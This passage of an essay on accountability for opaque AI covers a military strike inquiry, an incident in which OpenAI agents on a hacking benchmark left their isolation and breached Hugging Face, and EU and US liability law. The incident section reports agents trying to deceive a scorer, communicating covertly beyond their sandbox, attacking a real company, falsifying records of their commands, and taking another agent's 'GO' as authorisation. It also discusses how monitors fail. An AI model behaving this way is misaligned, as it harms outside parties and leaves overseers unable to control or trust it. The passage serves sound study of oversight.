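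The developers of the image recognition system might have been unable to explain why it picked out that vehicle. But there was a vehicle, so the detection seems to have been correct. The commander decided that its occupants were a legitimate target, and he could have given his reasons.

### An inquiry without a report

The Pentagon had apparently still not published its Minab inquiry by late November 2026. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on. The Associated Press points out that the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American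 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

The people and organisations involved have given these public answers, according to the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times and The Decoder:

| Who | Part in the strike | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Oversees the main target database | Pointed to the thorough work of its analysts |
| Centcom | Carried out the strike and ordered the inquiry | Its commander told Congress that he was committed to transparency |
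| Palantir | Built Maven | Says it is not responsible for the data |
| Pete Hegseth | Cut the civilian-harm teams | Says the report will come out at an appropriate time |
| President Trump | His administration demanded a massive opening attack | Says he does not think the United States did it |

None of these answers would explain to a parent in Minab why the military mistook the school for a base. The anonymous officials have given a plausible explanation, but nobody can question them about it in public, and the government has not adopted it. The obstacles are secrecy and the division of work among several organisations. Centcom has also been reviewing the findings about its own strike, so it is a poor substitute for the independent forum in Bovens's definition of accountability.

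Outside bodies have tried to take on that role. In September, UN investigators reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but they cannot make the Pentagon explain its actions.

Congress has more power. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one of several such demands. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. If the bill lets the Pentagon decide when the inquiry is complete, the 30 days may not begin for a long time.

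In November, Representative Thomas Massie tried to have the House impeach Hegseth, partly over the deaths in Minab and the cuts to the civilian-harm staff. The UnPopulist's *There Is No Good Reason Not to Impeach Trump’s Rogue Cabinet Members* reports that the House voted 211–204 to send the charges to a committee, where they will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will control the House from January and could try again, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026). Impeachment would at least make a senior official answer for decisions that weakened the checks. But the charges also cover the legality of the whole war and the killing of alleged drug smugglers at sea, so a trial might reveal little about how the school became a target.

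Karen Gibson, a retired general who once ran intelligence at Centcom, told a panel in March that a commander would "ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. As far as is publicly known, no commander has been held responsible.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into software through a known weakness and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal server, and from there they reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

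On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI for the report. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

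### What the agents were trying to do

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July. ExploitGym's creators had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness could not be used to break in. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Within hours, agents had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked.

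This changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In July, Fortune had reported that they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI still lists attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause, but it also describes how thinking about the scorer led the agents to persist. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them but not one that already has them and wants to deceive whoever marks them.

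The agents were also wrong to think the attack could raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flag.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. One agent stopped after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. When another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

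The investigators learned all this from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The planted-hint experiments showed that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced a model, but the motives stated in these transcripts are more credible than usual. The agents wrote down plans that any reader would condemn, and their actions on the message board fit the motive they gave. They also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not see their reasoning, so they had less reason to disguise it. Still, the transcripts cannot rule out other influences that the agents never mentioned.

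### What stayed uncertain

The records were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% did so at least once, making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, and the false entries were small tests. But a more skilful deception would have been harder to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed one.

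The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. The results depended on the instructions. Earlier estimates of the share of interested agents were around 50% instead of 20% when tampering was defined more loosely. The investigators were also using Sol to examine an incident in which other Sol agents had played a minor part. Nothing suggests that Sol tried to mislead them, but an investigation into human misconduct would avoid such an arrangement.

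They also could not question the research model or run it again, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. A new run could have tested their explanation, for example by telling half the agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If those agents stopped once they had the flag while the others carried on, the false belief about the scorer would be a cause of the behavior and not only something the agents talked about.

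The hardest question is why training produced a model that behaved like this. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training reinforced it. It says this "may have contributed" to the attack. It also believes that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Both explanations are reasonable, but OpenAI did not test them, which would have required an expensive retraining of the model without those features. The outside investigators could not check them because the agreed scope excluded the model's training. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

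This is a mild form of developer-level opacity. OpenAI has the model's parameters and a large store of its written reasoning. It can explain well what the agents were trying to get, but only tentatively why they were willing to go so far to get it.

### When thousands of agents run at once

No one approved the agents' actions one by one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, too many for people to review every action. If 10,000 agents ran at once, each took one action a minute, and a reviewer needed 30 seconds to judge an action, OpenAI would need 5,000 people reviewing at all times, or 15,000 people across three daily shifts.

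*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why overseeing even a single agent is hard. The reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it chooses and what has already happened, which arrive faster than she can read. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough harmless requests she stops paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The longer she relies on the agent, the more she may lose the skills she needs to judge its work.

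This is a position paper, and its evidence includes users' own reports and studies of people writing essays with AI, so the long-term loss of skill is less certain than the immediate overload. It also contains little about fleets of thousands of agents, which add a problem that more reviewers would not solve. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note for itself in some outside system. A reviewer who saw only that agent would probably approve. Another reviewer, who saw only a second agent opening the note, would also have little reason to object. The danger came from the two actions together, and neither reviewer would see both.

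An approval step is useful only if the system can verify who is approving. The agent that waited for "GO" was right to stop for approval, but it accepted that approval from another agent with no authority to give it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the results. Setting limits is the only one that doesn't get harder as the number of agents grows, because one rule can cover all of them. OpenAI relied on such a rule when it isolated the agents, and had no second barrier when they got around it.

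Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to use a reviewer's attention better:

- The agent can do routine work freely but must stop before a few specified kinds of action.
- It presents related actions together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole.
- The deployer gives a break or more training to reviewers who miss planted errors.

They also warn developers against treating approval as proof that an agent did well. A model trained on the approvals of tired reviewers may learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

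OpenAI's main response is to use other programs to monitor its agents. These monitors, which read the agents' chains of thought, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, and the next incident may look different. Monitoring also depends on models writing down what they intend, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

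People still have to act on the alerts. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In that time, the 10,000 agents in the example would take 300,000 actions. OpenAI therefore wants programs to shut down the most dangerous activity automatically, eventually without waiting for anyone. The final human decision would then be whether to restart the agents, rather than whether to stop them. That is a more realistic job, because the person would have time to investigate and would make one decision instead of thousands.

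### Who answered

OpenAI accepted responsibility for conduct it had not ordered. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its failings, including the missing monitors and its slow response to early warnings. It did not claim that the agents' independence excused it, although Matthias's argument might allow that claim.

The excuse would have been weak in any case, because OpenAI was in much the same position as the driver who chose to drink before driving. It did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face, but as early as late May a team there had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what these signs meant. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and the company restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)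 reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

The analyst's note about Minab had also not reached the people who could have acted on it. In both organisations, someone saw the warning sign in time, and preventing the harm did not require explaining a model.

OpenAI also had fewer ways to avoid the blame. It had built the model, run the test and managed the server, so it could not point to a supplier or a customer. It could not easily have kept quiet either, because Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. At Minab, by contrast, the military controls most of the evidence and can classify it, and several organisations can each blame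 another for the decisive mistake.

OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. It chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment, but they acknowledge that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry that companies might not invite outsiders again. They only partly met Bovens's definition of a forum, since they could ask questions and pass judgement but could not impose consequences. OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its training and withdraw the model.

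Nobody became a moral crumple zone, partly because there was no reviewer whose hurried approvals the company could have blamed.

OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence why its model behaved as it did, but Hugging Face knows who was responsible, which safeguards were missing and what OpenAI says it has changed. The families in Minab have had no such account from the US government. The Pentagon could probably explain every important step that led to the strike, but it has not done so.

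## Liability and disclosure rules for faults that cannot be traced

Hugging Face learned what had gone wrong because OpenAI decided to publish its findings. The patient whose tumour the screening network missed may never get a similar explanation. If she wants compensation, she will usually have to sue for negligence and prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Both can be hard to prove when nobody can explain the network's output.

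### What an opaque model hides from a court

American courts often assess reasonable care using Judge Learned Hand's formula. Under it, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (*P*) multiplied by the size of that harm (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the network's developer could have tested it on 5,000 more scans for €200,000. If the tests had a 10% chance of preventing €5 million of harm, they were worth €500,000, and skipping them was negligent. If the chance was only 2%, they were worth €100,000, and skipping them was reasonable. Engineers can use records of other bolts to estimate how often a steel bolt will break, but nobody can read a new network's weaknesses from its parameters, so one side's expert could defend 10% and the other side's 2%.

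In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin also sees a problem with *B*, the burden of precautions. A radiologist cannot verify a pattern that no human eye can see, and a developer cannot check billions of parameters one by one. Courts may then assume from the accident itself that someone was careless. Htin is right about the radiologist but overstates the developer's difficulty. Testing is a precaution with a price, and a developer can test a network without understanding it.

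Causation is a separate problem. Even if the patient proves that the developer should have run the extra tests, the developer can reply that an improved network might have missed her tumour too. To find out, someone would have to retrain the network and run her scan through it, and the result could depend on how they chose to retrain it.

Some errors by opaque systems are easy to judge. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer C$812. The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot made the mistake, because an airline can be expected to state its own fares correctly. A missed tumour is harder to judge, because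 nobody can expect a screening program to find every one, and a miss does not by itself show that anyone was careless.

### Suing the developer under the new EU directive

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, rather than on whether anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date and, with few exceptions, may not make it stricter or more lenient. A network sold earlier stays under the old rules, which lack the new directive's presumptions.

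Suppose the patient's hospital bought its network after that date. Her claim would go roughly as follows.

The directive defines software as a product, so she can sue the network's developer as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. The hospital is not liable under the directive just for using the network, but it would count as a manufacturer if it had built the network for its own use or substantially modified it outside the developer's control, perhaps by retraining it on its own scans.

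The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the refusal of a loan. A tumour that grew for a year without treatment qualifies if medical evidence shows that the delay made the patient worse.

The claimant must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. The developer cannot disclose a reason it does not know, but it can hand over test results, complaints from other hospitals and records of updates. If it refuses, the court presumes the network was defective.

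A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning after sale and, if it is meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so. One missed tumour would probably not prove a defect. But suppose the developer advertised that the network misses 10 of every 100 faint tumours, and the disclosed records show that it misses 30 of every 100 on the type of scanner the patient's hospital uses. That is good evidence of a defect, even if nobody knows its cause.

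**The causal link.** Once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her harm if such a defect typically causes harm of that kind, as it surely does with a late diagnosis. The developer may try to rebut this presumption by showing that 10 of the network's 30 misses would have happened even if it had performed as advertised. The defect would then account for the other 20, so the chance that it caused her miss would be two in three, and the developer would probably lose. If the network had missed 15 instead of 30, the defect would account for only 5, the chance would be one in three, and the developer would have a much better argument.

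The records might also contain too little information to settle either point. The directive has another presumption for such cases, which applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that whatever she cannot prove is at least likely. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the directive's recitals add that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that she faces these difficulties. She must argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove it.

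Htin describes this rule as requiring courts to presume a causal link whenever complexity makes the link too hard to prove, but this leaves out the second condition. A patient who can say only that the network is a black box and that she was harmed will lose. Htin also suggests that a developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it followed safety standards. Following a standard may help show that the network was as safe as people could expect, but it is a defence in itself only if legal requirements caused the defect.

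### What the doctor's signature changes

The radiologist approved the result, and the developer will probably say that she should have caught the mistake. Under Article 13, the developer is still liable to the patient for all the damage, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce it. The developer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

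If a court had applied this rule in *Benavides* and found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of a third of it, because the driver was a third party to the people he hit.

Medsker and Virmani share Green's worry that a required human review can work as a "liability shield" for the organisation. Article 13 removes much of that protection for developers, but only against claims by the patient. After paying her, a developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The two could still argue about the radiologist's forty-second review, but the patient would not have to wait for the result.

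If a developer sold the network as an aid, with instructions that a radiologist must read every scan independently, it could also argue that there was no defect. Judges have to consider those instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Given the many experiments on automation bias, the developer would struggle to claim that it could not foresee a busy radiologist relying on its software.

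### A defence based on the limits of knowledge

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the network was on sale or under the developer's control. This development-risk defence seems to suit developers who cannot explain how their network works, because they could argue that they had no way of knowing about its blind spot.

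The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this developer knew. The developer would have to prove that no available test could have revealed the problem. Testing enough scans from one type of scanner would reveal a blind spot for faint tumours on those scans. The developer might be able to prove the defence for a failure that occurs only in an extremely rare combination of circumstances.

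The directive lets member states keep existing laws that deny the defence, and introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all under the old rules. A patient's chances of winning a claim over the same network could therefore depend on where she lives.

Developers also cannot avoid liability for a defect that appeared after the sale if it resulted from an update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule suits networks that developers retrain often. The patient generally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

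### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive does not help someone who wants to sue a hospital or bank for using an AI system carelessly. The European Commission proposed a companion law for such claims in 2022. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that another party's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

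The proposal would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's output, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. Where national law allowed compensation, these rules could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory program.

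The proposal might have done little for the tumour patient. One of its recitals excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting, because the damage could then be traced to that person. The drafters assumed that a human reviewer makes a fault traceable, but tracing the decision to a radiologist who could not have seen the shadow does not explain the error. With the proposal gone, each country's ordinary negligence law governs claims against hospitals and other deployers.

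### The right to an explanation in EU law

People refused credit usually have no injury to sue over, so a duty to give them reasons may be more useful. The leading European case began when a phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her information that suggested her credit was very good.

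An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. The city of Vienna then refused to enforce the decision, saying the agency had done enough. Another court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same method, so that she could check the answer. The agency claimed its methods were a trade secret.

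In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. If an organisation claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not have a general rule that trade secrets override this right.

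As in SCHUFA, the model was opaque because it was kept secret, so the Court did not have to decide what a lender must do when its own developers cannot explain the model. But the Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

A lender can give that kind of counterfactual explanation for an opaque network by changing an input and running the network again. It can even show a difference that Shapley values conceal. Take the earlier example of two scoring systems that both give an applicant a risk score of 50 for a short credit history and several recent applications, and suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 20:

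| | Score when the combination matters | Score when the factors simply add |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant as she is | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| Without the recent applications | 10, accepted | 25, refused |
| With a longer history | 10, accepted | 25, refused |
| Shapley value of each factor | 25 | 25 |

The applicant can learn from the counterfactual whether waiting for her recent applications to drop off her record would be enough. The counterfactual is true of the network, but a lender could choose the change that makes it look most reasonable and leave out a more embarrassing one. The counterfactual also does not show why the network treats the combination as a risk. Whether it describes the "principles actually applied" is debatable, but the Court's suggestion implies that a tested counterfactual can be enough. An untested explanation of the network's reasoning should not be accepted,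 even if it is plausible.

### When a person made the final decision

The right in CK's case applies to automated decisions, including scores that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect because it also applies when a person makes the decision. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

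The right in Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not cover medical devices regulated under other EU safety laws, so the tumour patient could not use it to ask about the screening network. Since the EU has postponed the Act's main high-risk rules, it is doubtful how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

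If Article 86 is read narrowly, a deployer could comply without explaining the model. A bank might tell an applicant that the officer gave most weight to the network's score and also considered the applicant's rent. The applicant would then know whether a person really made the decision. If the "main elements" of the decision also include the factors behind the score, the bank would need a post-hoc explanation, and the article sets no standard for how accurate it must be.

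### American lenders still have to give reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons, whatever method it used to decide. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied this rule to opaque models. Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own methods was "not a cognizable defense". A note added that post-hoc explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, and that checking may be impossible for some models.

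The CFPB withdrew that text on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents in all. Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's position that it should withdraw even lawful guidance, and reissue it only if it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies.

The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, which comes from a statute and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The bureau changed Regulation B in April 2026, but the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) does not list the notices among the core changes. Lenders have lost an official statement on opaque models. NCLC explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

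An example in the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how precise a lender's stated reasons must be. A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and enough income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal advised against writing "insufficient income", which would be false, or "immigration status", which was not the actual reason. A person who made the decision can draw this distinction, but a method that assigns shares of a network's score to its inputs might report "income" or "residency" and make the error the journal warns against.

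A post-hoc explanation can still satisfy the rule if it correctly identifies the factors that mattered most. The lender does not have to explain how those factors affected the decision, so it could name the short history and the recent applications without mentioning their combined effect. It should check that changing those factors changes the decision and that different attribution methods identify the same factors. If the methods disagree and no test can settle which is right, the lender cannot know that its notice is accurate and should not use the model, as the 2022 guidance correctly stated.

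A lender that adds a loan officer to the process must still give applicants the reasons for a refusal. Under the CFPB's commentary, those reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the network's score led to the refusal, the lender must give the factors in the score, even if an officer signed the letter. If the applicant passed on the score but the officer refused the application, the reasons must be the ones the officer considered. If a borderline score sent the application to an officer who then refused it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

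The three duties compare as follows:

| Duty | When it applies | What the person must be told | Can a post-hoc explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Automated decisions, including scores a lender draws strongly on | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Probably, if it is a tested counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most systems listed in Annex III, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, but the required accuracy is unclear |
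| Regulation B | Refusals of credit by any method | The specific principal reasons | Yes, if the lender can confirm that it names the right factors |

### Holding a vendor liable for a pattern

A person may also be able to use an opaque system's results to challenge it, without asking for an explanation of them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 instead of the employers.

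Workday argued that its customers, not Workday, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their candidate screening to it. She was concerned that employers and vendors could otherwise escape discrimination law by giving the work to software. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

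The surviving claims in *Mobley v. Workday* rely on disparate impact, the idea that a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it. If the software recommended 30% of younger applicants and 15% of equally qualified older ones, the difference would be strong evidence of disparate impact even if nobody could explain any individual recommendation. Workday could not defend itself by saying that its developers do not know why the software favors younger applicants.

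The CFPB has gone in the opposite direction on credit. Its April 2026 changes removed disparate impact from Regulation B. A neutral factor can now violate the rule only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. Nobody chooses the patterns that a neural network learns, so intent will be very hard to prove. A lender that tests its network for unequal results may also create evidence that it knew about them. The 2022 guidance noted that the duty to give reasons was meant to discourage discrimination, but the reasons given to one applicant cannot reveal a pattern across thousands.

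### Relieving the human of responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. To be authorised, the car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car gives enough warning. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay victims first and recover the money from others later.

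The government can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, without finding out why a network mistook one object for another. It only needs to know that the car's driving fell below the required standard, which is at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Independent inspectors investigate crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

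This would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or George McGee in Florida. Both cars needed a person to watch the road, so neither could have been authorised, and the person watching would have kept the ordinary duties of a driver. The Act also restricts marketing that might make people think a supervised system drives itself, which was one of the complaints against Tesla. But the Act moves responsibility only after a regulator has accepted that the car does not need supervision. A similar rule for radiology would require evidence that the network can clear scans safely by itself, and the Swedish trial did not test whether it can.

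### Sending in outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) relies on outside audits. An audit can find problems before anyone is hurt, and it does not depend on a victim who can afford a lawyer. An auditor does not need to know why an opaque model produced a particular output to repeat its tests, check whether staff reported failures, and see whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

But a general audit can miss an uncommon fault. Suppose 2% of tumours are of a kind that the network misses 30% of the time. If an auditor tests it on 500 scans with tumours, about ten will be of that kind and the network will miss about three of them, which are unlikely to stand out. A hospital that reports its missed tumours by type might find the problem sooner.

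Audits may also become formalities, and Htin's own proposal shows how. Htin would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show it had followed a recognised process for managing risk, such as the one published by NIST, the American standards agency. Such a process is easier to check than a network, but a developer could complete every document and still sell a network that misses tumours in images from a common scanner. If the documents then protect the developer in court, it has more reason to improve them than to improve the network.

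An audit is more useful if the auditor chooses the tests, publishes the results and does not depend on the developer for future work. Courts should treat a clean audit as evidence, not as immunity from liability. The EU directive roughly does this, since a developer with good documentation is still liable if its product is defective.

### Would stricter liability keep useful systems away?

Htin fears that liability without fault would act as a tax on innovation, especially for developers of open-source models who cannot control how others use them. The directive already exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the result. A large manufacturer can also agree by contract not to reclaim compensation it has paid from a small software supplier.

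The worry is more serious for medicine. In the earlier example, the network reduced missed tumours overall but led to 4 new misses in every 100 tumours. If a law made the developer pay €200,000 for each new miss, the developer would have to add €800,000 to its price for every 100 tumours. The hospital would save little in return, because it pays nothing for tumours its radiologists miss without fault. A hospital short of money might refuse the network, and its patients would be worse off.

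The directive largely avoids this by requiring a defect. A network that performs as well as people are entitled to expect is not defective just because it misses a tumour, so its developer would not pay for all 4. The Council of the EU (2024) circulated a draft text predicting that the new rules would encourage companies to adopt AI by giving them more legal certainty. The law's supporters hope for this effect, but nobody can measure it until courts have applied the rules for some years. Insurers may learn sooner because, as Htin points out, they collect accident data across many companies and can charge less for safer systems.

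### Money without reasons

A patient may win her claim and still not learn why the network missed her tumour. The court may have applied the presumption for excessive difficulty because nobody could explain the error. The developer has some incentive to investigate, since a good explanation could rebut the presumption, but paying compensation might be cheaper. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Settled cases will not appear in the database, so another hospital may never hear about the fault.

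Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes judging accountability by what the affected person can do, including contesting a decision, obtaining an explanation and compelling a correction. By that test, damages alone are a weak remedy. They pay for the patient's treatment, but the network may keep missing the same kind of tumour in other patients unless a regulator or the hospital acts.

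The refused loan applicant, by contrast, may be entitled to reasons, which she can use to correct her record or apply again. But the directive does not cover her financial loss, so she will probably get no money for a mistaken refusal unless the lender broke another law, such as the GDPR.
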